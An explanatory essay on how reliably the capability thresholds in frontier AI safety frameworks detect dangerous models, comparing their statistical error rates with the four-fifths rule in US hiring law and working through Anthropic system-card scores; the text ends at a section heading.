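# How reliable are bright-line thresholds in frontier AI safety policies?

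## Capability thresholds and the errors a test can make

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards once one of its most advanced models reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A threshold might be, for instance, enough skill in biology to help an amateur make a known pathogen. Developers usually describe the threshold in words, run tests, and then decide whether the results mean that the model meets the description. Test results are noisy, so some of these decisions will be wrong, and how often they are wrong is partly a question of statistics.

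Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to spot catastrophic capabilities. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do.

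The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, describes the structure as "if-then". If a model has the ability, the developer must add the safeguards. The appeal is that developers can avoid paying for heavy protections years too early without waiting for a disaster to add them. Under most frameworks, the developer then assesses whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is low enough for release. A developer that wrongly decides its model is below the capability threshold may never make that assessment.

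### Who has thresholds, and what they say

METR, a research organisation that helped introduce frontier AI safety policies, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Companies use different names for these thresholds, such as Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds", but they serve the same purpose.

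That count dates from December 2025, and the companies have kept revising their policies. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR read with one that has no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used that version when it compared the framework with its rivals' in July 2026. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. The company was still applying that version in September 2026, although it had announced a month earlier that it would revise it.

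In summary, the two companies' thresholds for misuse, and OpenAI's for AI research, come to this:

| Area | OpenAI, "High" | OpenAI, "Critical" | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle with no person involved | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
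| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Matches the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Covered by separate levels |

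Google's misuse thresholds depend on how much additional harm the world should expect because a model exists. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do, regardless of the harm that results. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's "High" definition without crossing Google's threshold. They add that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

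Laws also use a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. These thresholds determine which models and developers a law applies to, but they do not measure whether a model can do anything dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

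### From a sentence to a score

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's cyber capability is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do that by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". One way to reach the higher "Critical" level is to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

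A threshold worded like that cannot be tested directly, because it does not define "reasonably hardened" or specify whether five systems count as "many". Two experts could know everything about a model and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. The framework does not settle such points with a list of tests and scores, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes the lack of detail about the capability tests.

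So the developer has to choose tests that can stand in for the wording. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the options in common use:

- The cheapest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions or tasks), the developer infers that it is no more dangerous.
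- A developer can also test for a particular skill that experts think is holding attackers back. If the model lacks the skill, the bottleneck remains.
- The most direct and most expensive option is to simulate a large part of an attack. In biology, this could mean giving novices a safe version of the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how many succeed.

Each of these can serve as a rule-out test, meaning a test on which a low score counts as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Such a test needs an evaluation cutoff, the score below which a result counts as low. In the comparison with an older model, the older model's score is the cutoff, even if it isn't labeled as one.

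Published cutoffs are fairly rare. Magic, a company that builds coding models, included one in its AGI Readiness Policy. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems, Magic has committed to setting up a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, before it develops such models much further or releases them.

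Two people who run LiveCodeBench on the same model in the same way should get similar scores, and they will agree on what 50% means. But solving contest problems is very different from breaking into a company's network, and there is no obvious reason why a coding model should start to become dangerous at 50% rather than at 40% or 70%. OpenAI's definition describes what people actually fear, but it is hard to check. Microsoft defends such qualitative thresholds in its framework on the grounds that they offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still immature.

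Even a hacking test can fail to measure the capability that a threshold describes. ExploitBench, which OpenAI ran on its Astra model before designating it "Critical" in September 2026, measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but the "Critical" definition concerns undiscovered ones. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model meets that definition, which is one reason to have specialists try the model on real software as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports scores and expert findings together but does not say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

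After a model is tested, people must judge the results. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A "High" finding in cybersecurity then requires security controls, protections against misuse before the model goes to outside users, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. A "Critical" finding requires safeguards during development. As written, the framework also requires the company to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards at that level would be.

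A lot hangs on the score, then, even where it does not decide the matter alone.

### A small invented example

Suppose a developer writes 40 hacking tasks and decides in advance that a model is above the threshold if it solves 20 or more. Suppose also, generously, that the tasks are exactly the right ones, so that a model is dangerous if, and only if, it would solve at least half of an endless supply of similar tasks. That long-run share is the model's true success rate, which the developer can only estimate from the 40 attempts.

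The model solves 18. The developer's *estimate* of the true success rate is therefore 18 divided by 40, or 45%. A fresh set of 40 tasks would probably have produced a slightly different figure, and the *standard error* says how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth. For a success rate p measured on n independent tasks, the formula is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which here gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 0.08. The estimate is 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

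A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from roughly 30% to 60%. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular interval does, though people often read it that way. By the developer's rule the model is below the threshold, since 18 is less than 20, but the interval includes 50%, so the data are consistent with a true rate on either side of the line.

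Now suppose a model's true rate is 60%, which makes it dangerous. By chance, it will still solve fewer than 20 of the 40 tasks about 7% of the time, and the developer will wrongly judge it to be below the threshold. This error is called a *missed crossing*. The test correctly identifies the model as above the threshold the other 93% of the time, and this percentage is the test's *power*.

A test's power is meaningful only for an effect of a stated size. If the true rate is 55%, the model is still over the threshold, but by less, and the power of the same test drops to about 79%, so it would miss roughly one such model in five. A developer that describes its test as sensitive should be able to say how dangerous a model has to be for the test to detect it reliably.

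The opposite error is a *false alarm*, where a model is judged to be above the threshold when it is below. A model with a true rate of 40% would solve 20 or more tasks about 13% of the time.

With only 40 tasks, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. If the developer lowers the cutoff from 20 tasks to 16, it will miss the model whose true rate is 60% less than 1% of the time, but it will raise a false alarm for the 40% model more than half the time. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better evidence, and the simplest way to get that is to run more tasks.

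The standard error measures only chance variation in the score. It does not include the error that results if the tasks are the wrong ones, or if the developer puts too little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model's best work.

### Who pays for each error

Which error should a developer worry about more? That depends on what each one costs, and the two bills go to different people.

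After a missed crossing, the developer releases a model with a dangerous ability without the protections its own policy requires. The harm falls on the people an attacker targets and on everyone who relies on the systems that go down. Most of them will have had no dealings with the developer and no say in how it set its threshold. The possible losses are very large. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A missed crossing is also hard to notice, because a developer that believes its model is safe has less reason to keep looking for problems and may discover the mistake only through an incident.

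A false alarm first affects the developer, which delays a product and pays for protections it did not need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while the company was tightening its safeguards after a security incident and early evidence about Astra, gives some idea of the burden. It said that the new monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, and that securing the company's research systems had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI considers those measures justified, but the ones prompted by the evidence about Astra would have been just as burdensome if that evidence had been misleading. A developer that holds back a harmless model may also lose ground to a rival that tests less carefully.

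False alarms also affect users. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it warned that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and it initially limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Restrictions like these delay some defenders who want to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. If the model was never dangerous enough to need the restrictions, those flaws stay open longer without any safety benefit in return. A false alarm therefore causes safety harms of its own, though they are usually smaller and easier to recover from than the harms the thresholds exist to prevent.

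## The four-fifths rule in hiring and what its critics showed

Since 1978, American hiring law has also had a numerical cutoff, the four-fifths rule, as a rough test of whether an employer's selection process disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group. The rule converts a comparison of two noisy percentages into a pass-or-fail result, and within a year of its adoption statisticians were publishing calculations of how often that result would be wrong.

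The rule belongs to the law on *disparate impact*. An employer can discriminate without meaning to by applying to everyone a standard that screens out one group far more than another and has little to do with the job. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers such cases. Raghavan and Kim recount in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that different federal agencies then developed different guidelines on hiring tests. In 1978 the main agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

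Under the Guidelines, an employer whose process has an "adverse impact" on some group must produce evidence that the process is valid, meaning roughly that it measures what the job requires. Validity studies are technical and expensive, and employers don't need one if their process has no adverse impact. So they badly wanted to know what counted as adverse impact, much as an AI developer wants to know what counts as reaching a capability threshold.

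### Calculating an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who got the job divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is

(the group's selection rate) / (the highest selection rate of any group)

Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way.

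The agencies worked through some examples in the EEOC's 1979 commentary, *Questions & Answers*. In one, 80 white people and 40 Black people apply for a job. The employer hires 48 of the white applicants (60%) and 12 of the Black applicants (30%). The impact ratio is 30/60, or 50%, well below the 80% cutoff. In another, the white selection rate is again 60%, and the rates for American Indians, Hispanics and Black applicants are 45%, 48% and 51%. Their impact ratios are 75%, 80% and 85%. The rule indicates adverse impact only against American Indians, since a ratio of exactly 80% passes.

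Nobody seems to have derived the 80% threshold from a study of error rates. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that an advisory committee first suggested the rule because statistical testing might be too difficult for many of the people who would have to enforce it. The EEOC then put the rule into the Guidelines without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would perform.

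### One changed hire

Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 75% and the employer fails the rule. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white applicant, the white rate would be 18.75% and the Black rate 20%. The impact ratio would then be about 94%, and the employer would pass.

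With fewer applicants, replacing one hire can reverse which group appears disadvantaged. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, an impact ratio of 67% against women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 67% against men.

The agencies knew about this. The example of the 16 and the 3 is their own, and their answer was that it is generally inappropriate to demand a validity study or bring a case when one different hire would make the lower-rate group the higher-rate one. The regulation itself contains several more exceptions:

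- A ratio below 80% may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.
- A ratio above 80% may still count if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying.
- Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked for other employers.

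The *Questions & Answers* also gives an example of a disparity that the rule misses. Suppose an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationwide. The pass rates are then 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 94%, well above the 80% threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies said they would find adverse impact in this case. The size of the disparity depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates.

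Raghavan and Kim make a related complaint about very selective employers. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule with a ratio of 75%, although the gap is half a percentage point. A firm that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with 81%, although the gap is 17 points. Raghavan and Kim don't claim to know which firm is the worse offender, since that depends on the job and the procedure, but the ratio alone seems unlikely to settle it.

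The four-fifths rule was never quite the bright line that people remember, but the ratio is the default way to judge adverse impact. Under the record-keeping provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer that uses another method should have a justification for doing so.

### How courts treat the rule, and whether it will survive

Courts have mostly declined to treat the rule as law. In 1988 the Supreme Court remarked that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and several federal appeals courts have since taken similar positions. Raghavan and Kim explain that a low ratio can be enough to start a plaintiff's case, but not always, particularly when few people applied. A high ratio does not rule out liability either. If the plaintiff succeeds at this stage, the burden shifts to the employer, who can still defend the practice as necessary to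 the business.

Courts also use a test of statistical significance, either alongside the rule or in place of it. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, complains that the two methods often give opposite answers and that judges can pick whichever one supports the view they already hold. This is a serious objection to any system that has two tests and no rule for choosing between them.

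The Guidelines may not last much longer. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). The Office of Personnel Management removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

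The EEOC has also announced plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists November 2026 as the projected date for a final rule, which would take effect in January 2027. The plan has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appeared to have been published by early December.

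Rescission would not make disparate impact legal. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring cases. The EEOC's action also would not bind the other agencies that signed the Guidelines. *US federal*, a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper, advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems accountable.

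The dispute is over whether unequal outcomes should matter legally at all. The statistical objections to the four-fifths rule are much older and would apply to a cutoff in any field.

### How often chance alone breaks the ratio

Even when two groups have the same chance of getting a job, their observed selection rates will differ a little through random variation. If the rates differ enough, the employer fails the four-fifths rule. This is a false alarm, or type I error. A type II error is finding no adverse impact when one group really does have a worse chance.

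Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated both error rates for a range of true selection rates and concluded that the rule would miss many cases of real discrimination and fail a substantial fraction of fair employers. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, worked out the exact error probabilities for an employer with a fixed number of places to fill. This situation is common and applies to the examples above, where each extra hire from one group takes a place from the other and so changes both selection rates.

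Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 30%. One group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 30% of the time, and the employer will fail the test despite treating everyone alike. With 500 applicants in each group, this happens about 2% of the time.

If one group's true selection rate is 30% and the other's is 21%, the true impact ratio is 70%, so the employer should fail the test. With 100 applicants in each group, it will still pass about 30% of the time.

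Real selection processes are more complicated than this, and Roth and colleagues tried to simulate some of that complexity. The applicants in their model had to clear two hurdles in a row, as when an employer gives a written test and then interviews the people who did well. In the first of two studies, the researchers drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. They varied the number of applicants (200, 400 or 2,000), the minority share and how selective the hurdles were.

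With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and hurdles that let through 30% or 10% of people, the four-fifths rule gave false alarms between 10% and 35% of the time. Only 24 of those applicants are from the minority group, and a hurdle that lets through 10% of them leaves two or three, so one person more or fewer can change the result.

The second study used average score differences between groups of the size that employers see. An employer that used a test of cognitive ability followed by a structured interview could expect to fail the rule about 75% of the time. Not all of these failures are false alarms, since the groups did differ on the test. They could reflect chance, a genuine difference in scores, an unfair procedure or some mixture, and an investigator cannot tell which from the ratio. When three-quarters of the employers using a fairly ordinary hiring process fail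 the rule, it is also little help in deciding which of them to investigate.

### Why significance tests did not solve the problem

A significance test would find adverse impact only if a gap as large as the one observed had a low probability, conventionally below 5%, when the groups had equal chances. The legal scholar Elaine Shoben proposed replacing the four-fifths rule with this test as early as 1978 (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001, *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*). She called the rule "ill-conceived" because it ignores how many people applied and considers only the ratio between two rates, not the size of the gap between them.

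Roth and colleagues found that applying a significance test to cases that had failed the four-fifths ratio markedly reduced false alarms in moderately sized samples. They suggested that users of the rule might want to add this step.

*Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found that all of them had low power to detect real disparities in small samples, which limited their value where the four-fifths ratio is least reliable. Fisher's exact test, a popular choice for small samples, did especially badly because it requires such strong evidence of a difference. Roth and colleagues used that test for their pools of 200 and 400 applicants, so achieving some of the improvement they reported would probably mean missing real disparities.

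The table shows the size of this trade-off. A false alarm is a finding of adverse impact against one group when both have a true selection rate of 30%. The disparity to detect is the same as before, with true rates of 30% and 21%. The figures come from standard approximations and assume two groups of equal size.

| Applicants in each group | Four-fifths rule: false alarms | Four-fifths rule: catches the disparity | 5% significance test: false alarms | 5% significance test: catches the disparity |
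|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 64% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 30% | 70% | 5% | 31% |
| 500 | 2% | 89% | 5% | 91% |

With 100 applicants in each group, an investigator must either catch most real disparities of this size but falsely accuse three in ten fair employers, or falsely accuse few fair employers but miss more than two-thirds of the disparities. With 500 applicants, there is enough evidence for either method to work reasonably well, so the choice between them hardly matters.

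People also misread significance tests. Cascio and Aguinis stress that failing to find a significant difference does not show that the groups have equal chances. It may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal the difference. If an employer with 50 applicants in each group reports "no significant difference", that mostly reflects how few applicants it had. Raghavan and Kim's example of the more meaningful disparity is a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Even that gap isn't significant at the 5% level, because chance would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

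In very large samples, significance tests have the opposite fault, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If 10,000 people apply from each group and the employer hires 90% of one and 89% of the other, the difference is statistically significant even though the impact ratio is 99%. The best-known legal example is *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which a federal appeals court considered the city's drug test for police officers. According to Eissenstat, a difference of 1% between white and Black officers was enough to start the case, because the court did not require the difference to be practically significant as well.

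Eissenstat thinks that decision was wrong and wants courts to demand both kinds of significance. This seems sensible for big employers, but it doesn't help with small ones, because a second requirement can only make a real disparity harder to establish.

### Three groups, or ten

The comparison so far has been between two groups, but under the rule the agencies compare every group with the one that had the highest selection rate. The more groups there are, the wider the gap between the highest and lowest rates is likely to be through luck alone, even if every group has the same chance of getting the job.

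A fair employer is more likely to fail the four-fifths rule when more groups are compared. If each group has 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 30%, a fair employer fails about 30% of the time with two groups, about 55% with three, and about 84% with five. With ten groups, it almost always fails.

Greenberg calculated error rates for three groups as well as two. For up to ten groups, the paper also gives the number of applicants each group needs before the lowest selection rate can be expected to be at least four-fifths of the highest. At a true selection rate of 30%, an approximate version of this calculation gives about 60 applicants per group for two groups, about 135 for three and about 450 for ten. A large city government might have that many applicants for its police entrance exam, but most employers would not.

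This is also a fairly low bar. An employer that just meets it will still fail by chance more than 40% of the time, because the calculation only puts the *expected* gap at the cutoff, and the actual gap will often be larger.

The agencies limited the number of comparisons. The *Questions & Answers* tells employers to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant workforce, and to compare races with each other and men with women, without combining race and sex into groups such as Black women and white men. But the cutoff stays at 80% whether an employer compares two groups or six.

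### From auditing to optimising

All of this assumes that somebody calculates the ratio after the employer has hired people. Raghavan and Kim are more worried about cases where the calculation comes before the hiring.

Many employers now buy software that scores applicants, and the companies that build it know about the four-fifths rule. After training a model, developers often compare its selection rates for different groups. If they find a significant difference, they remove some of the data that contributes to it and retrain the model, repeating this until the model passes. Computer scientists have also developed ways to automate the process, by having software search for the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 80%.

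The pressure to meet the four-fifths ratio serves the law's purpose to some extent. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that it can lead firms to find models that are just as accurate and less lopsided. Their concern is that the ratio compares only selection rates, so a model can satisfy it without being any good or any fairer. A model that picked people at random would pass, on average, but would be useless for hiring. A model might also choose well among white applicants and badly among Black applicants while selecting the same share of each. Detecting this requires comparing the predictions with how people performed in the job, which the ratio doesn't measure.

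The developer also gets to choose the data. A model's impact ratio depends on the applicants it is tested on, so the same model might pass in New York and fail in Atlanta. This lets a developer improve the reported result without changing how the software treats real applicants. If it is worried about the result for one group, it can add more well-qualified members of that group to the test data. If an auditor insists on a significance test, it can use a smaller dataset, which is less likely to produce a significant difference.

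The Guidelines had a weakness of this kind long before machine learning. The agencies look first at the "bottom line", the employer's whole selection process for a job. If the overall ratio is acceptable, they usually won't examine the individual steps. An employer could therefore offset a badly skewed written test with generous interviews and never have to show that the test was valid.

Raghavan and Kim argue from incentives and don't estimate how many firms cheat. A developer who reruns the check until the model passes may sincerely believe that fairness requires this. But the resulting ratio is still weaker evidence of fairness than the same ratio from an employer who had never heard of the rule.

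The Justice Department's 2026 objection also partly concerns incentives, though it comes from the opposite political side. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". Civil rights lawyers would dispute that conclusion, but the mechanism is similar. Employers who know the target may aim for the number instead of asking whether their hiring process is sound.

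### The case for a crude screen

The agencies defended the rule in 1979, anticipating much of what Collins and Morris found three decades later. They wrote that when an employer has made only a modest number of selections, a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference. They preferred a "practical and easy-to-administer" measure that would show whether the difference was substantial.

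The rule is easy to administer. A personnel manager can do the calculation by hand and explain it to a rejected applicant. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, acknowledge its intuitive appeal and simple arithmetic but criticise its many ambiguities.

The agencies meant the ratio to be a basis for "drawing an initial inference and for requiring additional information", not for deciding whether an employer had broken the law. A false alarm therefore leads to more questions, and the employer gets a chance to show that the numbers are too small or that the test is valid. If this second look takes little effort, a screen that wrongly flags 30% of fair employers may be tolerable. Raghavan and Kim criticise the rule, but they accept that comparing selection rates is a reasonable first step when courts review past decisions and use judgement.

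The rule's main defence, that somebody will check its results, works better for false alarms than for misses. An employer that fails gets a second look, but the agencies usually don't check one that passes, so a miss tends to go uncorrected unless a private plaintiff brings a case. A good screen should therefore err heavily towards flagging too many employers. With 100 applicants in each group, the four-fifths rule still misses 30% of employers whose true impact ratio is 70%, which is a high miss rate for a screen.

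### How far the analogy goes

AI thresholds resemble the four-fifths rule because both compare a noisy estimate with a fixed number, without accounting for how much evidence supports the estimate. In the invented hacking test, the model solved 18 of 40 tasks against a cutoff of 20, so two more successes would have changed the verdict, just as one more hire would for the employer with 20 Black applicants. The same calculations of chance error, power and repeated comparisons apply to any rule with this structure.

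The four-fifths rule is only partly comparable to an AI evaluation threshold. An impact ratio compares two groups of people, and both selection rates are subject to chance. An evaluation cutoff is usually a fixed number, so only the model's score is subject to chance, and the result is somewhat more stable for the same amount of data. (An uplift ratio, which compares people who had a model's help with people who did not, is more like an impact ratio.) But hiring law has the advantage of a natural reference point, equal treatment. A ratio of 100% means that the groups were selected at the same rate, and one can argue about how far below that is too far. Developers have no comparable reference point for the share of hacking tasks a harmless model ought to solve.

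The samples also differ. In hiring, the sample is the actual applicants, each of whom the employer accepted or rejected. Cascio and Aguinis point out that one needs a significance test only to draw conclusions beyond those people, such as how the same procedure will treat future applicants. An employer with too few applicants can only wait for more.

An AI developer can write more tasks or rerun the old ones, so it has much less excuse for a small sample. But the developer chooses those tasks rather than drawing them at random from all the attacks a criminal might attempt, and a thousand badly chosen tasks would measure the wrong thing very precisely. The developer also has to decide before release, whereas an agency that is unsure about an employer can look at several years of hiring.

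The biggest difference between the hiring rule and AI thresholds is how much harm an error can do. A fair employer that fails the rule may have to pay for a validity study or a legal defence. An unfair employer that passes continues to deny people jobs, which seriously harms them, but the hiring records exist and a court may still remedy some of the harm later. A missed threshold crossing in AI could contribute to thousands of deaths, which a court could not reverse.

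The usual remedy in hiring law, a significance test at the 5% level, protects employers by treating them as fair unless the data are hard to explain by chance. A developer that copied this convention would treat its model as safe unless the score was significantly above the cutoff. In the 40-task example, the developer would flag the model only if it solved at least 26 tasks, rather than 20. The test would then miss a dangerous model with a true success rate of 60% about two-thirds of the time, compared with 7% under the original crude rule.

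## Chance variation in scores near a cutoff

A model whose true success rate is above the cutoff can score below it by chance. How often this happens depends mainly on how many tasks the developer runs and how far the true rate is above the cutoff.

Suppose a model earns 1 for each task it solves and 0 for each one it fails, and that its true success rate is p. Its average score per task is then p. A success is 1 − p away from that average and a failure is p away, so the variance (the average squared distance) is

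p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

The variances of independent tasks add, so the total score on n tasks has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a success rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p × (1 − p) / n. The square root of this is the standard error formula from the 40-task hacking example. For 42 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7.7 percentage points.

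Those numbers come from a real test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the tests the company ran before releasing the models. The test used 42 coding problems from a public benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each problem is a real bug report from a Python project, and the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Anthropic chose the problems that would probably take a software engineer more than an hour. The cutoff was a success rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Both models are now long out of date, but few developers have published so many scores next to the cutoffs they used.

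### The pass curve for 42 tasks

A pass curve shows how likely the developer is to judge a model below the cutoff at each true success rate. "Pass" here means passing as safe, so a pass by a model that is really above the cutoff is a missed crossing. These are the exact probabilities for a single run of 42 independent tasks:

| True success rate | Chance of a verdict of "below the cutoff" |
|---|---|
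| 35% | 98% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 45% | 79% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 55% | 31% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 65% | 3% |
| 70% | Under 1% |

A model whose true solve rate is exactly at the cutoff has a 56% chance of being classed as below it. The chance is higher than 50% because the rule requires a score *above* half, so a model that solves exactly 21 problems counts as below. If 21 counted as above, the chance of missing a model with a true solve rate of 60% would drop from 12% to 7%.

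It matters little that a model very close to the cutoff passes or fails largely by chance. A model with a true rate of 50.1% is hardly more dangerous than one at 49.9%, and Anthropic wrote that there is no "bright line" at which the capabilities this test tracks become concerning. It matters more how far above the cutoff a model can be and still have a good chance of passing. With 42 tasks, a model with a true rate of 55% passes almost a third of the time.

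To separate true rates of 45% and 55% with a cutoff halfway between them, the developer needs roughly

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

tasks, where d is the distance from the cutoff (0.05) and z depends on how much error it will accept. A 5% chance of error on each side means a z of 1.645 and about 270 tasks. Accepting a 10% chance reduces this to about 165, and insisting on 1% raises it to about 540. Because d is squared, separating 47.5% from 52.5% at the 5% level takes four times as many tasks, about 1,080. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems in total, and most of them are too easy for this purpose.

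### Which of the 2025 verdicts chance could reverse

The card also gives counts and cutoffs for two other tests. In one, the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic counted an attempt as a success if it scored at least 80% on a standard accuracy measure, and set the cutoff at a success rate of 20%. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. The other test had 33 questions about biological weapons, which experts graded by hand. The cutoff was matching or beating human experts on 27 of them, and each model did so on 17.

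An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every true rate that is plausible given the observed score. It excludes rates so low that they would produce a score at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce a score at least as low as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time.

| Test | Model | Result | Cutoff | Exact 95% interval |
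|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 (39.5%) | 50% | 26% to 57% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 (36.7%) | 50% | 22% to 52% |
| Deduplication | Opus 4 | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 20% | 19.5% to 48.0% |
| Deduplication | Sonnet 4 | 8 of 29 (27.6%) | 20% | 12.7% to 47.2% |
| Biology questions | Both | 17 of 33 (51.5%) | 82% | 34% to 69% |

The coding intervals round the scores to 17 and 15 and treat them as single runs, so they are probably too wide.

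Chance could easily have produced the deduplication verdict for Sonnet 4. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in at least 8 of 29 trials about 21% of the time. The equivalent figure for Opus 4 is 3%, so that verdict is fairly secure. Both models scored above the cutoff, so any error would have been a false alarm. Anthropic responded cautiously by declaring the test saturated and no longer using it to rule anything out.

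This kind of chance variation is very unlikely to explain the biology verdict. A model whose true rate was at the cutoff would score 17 or lower less than once in 10,000 tries. But the calculation assumes that the graders marked every answer correctly, and Anthropic warned that human grading gave the test "low scoring reliability". The verdict would change only if the graders had wrongly marked down at least ten of the 16 answers that fell short, which seems unlikely. Unreliable grading matters more when the difference between scores is small. Two earlier Claude models had scored 18, and the drop to 17 is too small to show a difference in ability.

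### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

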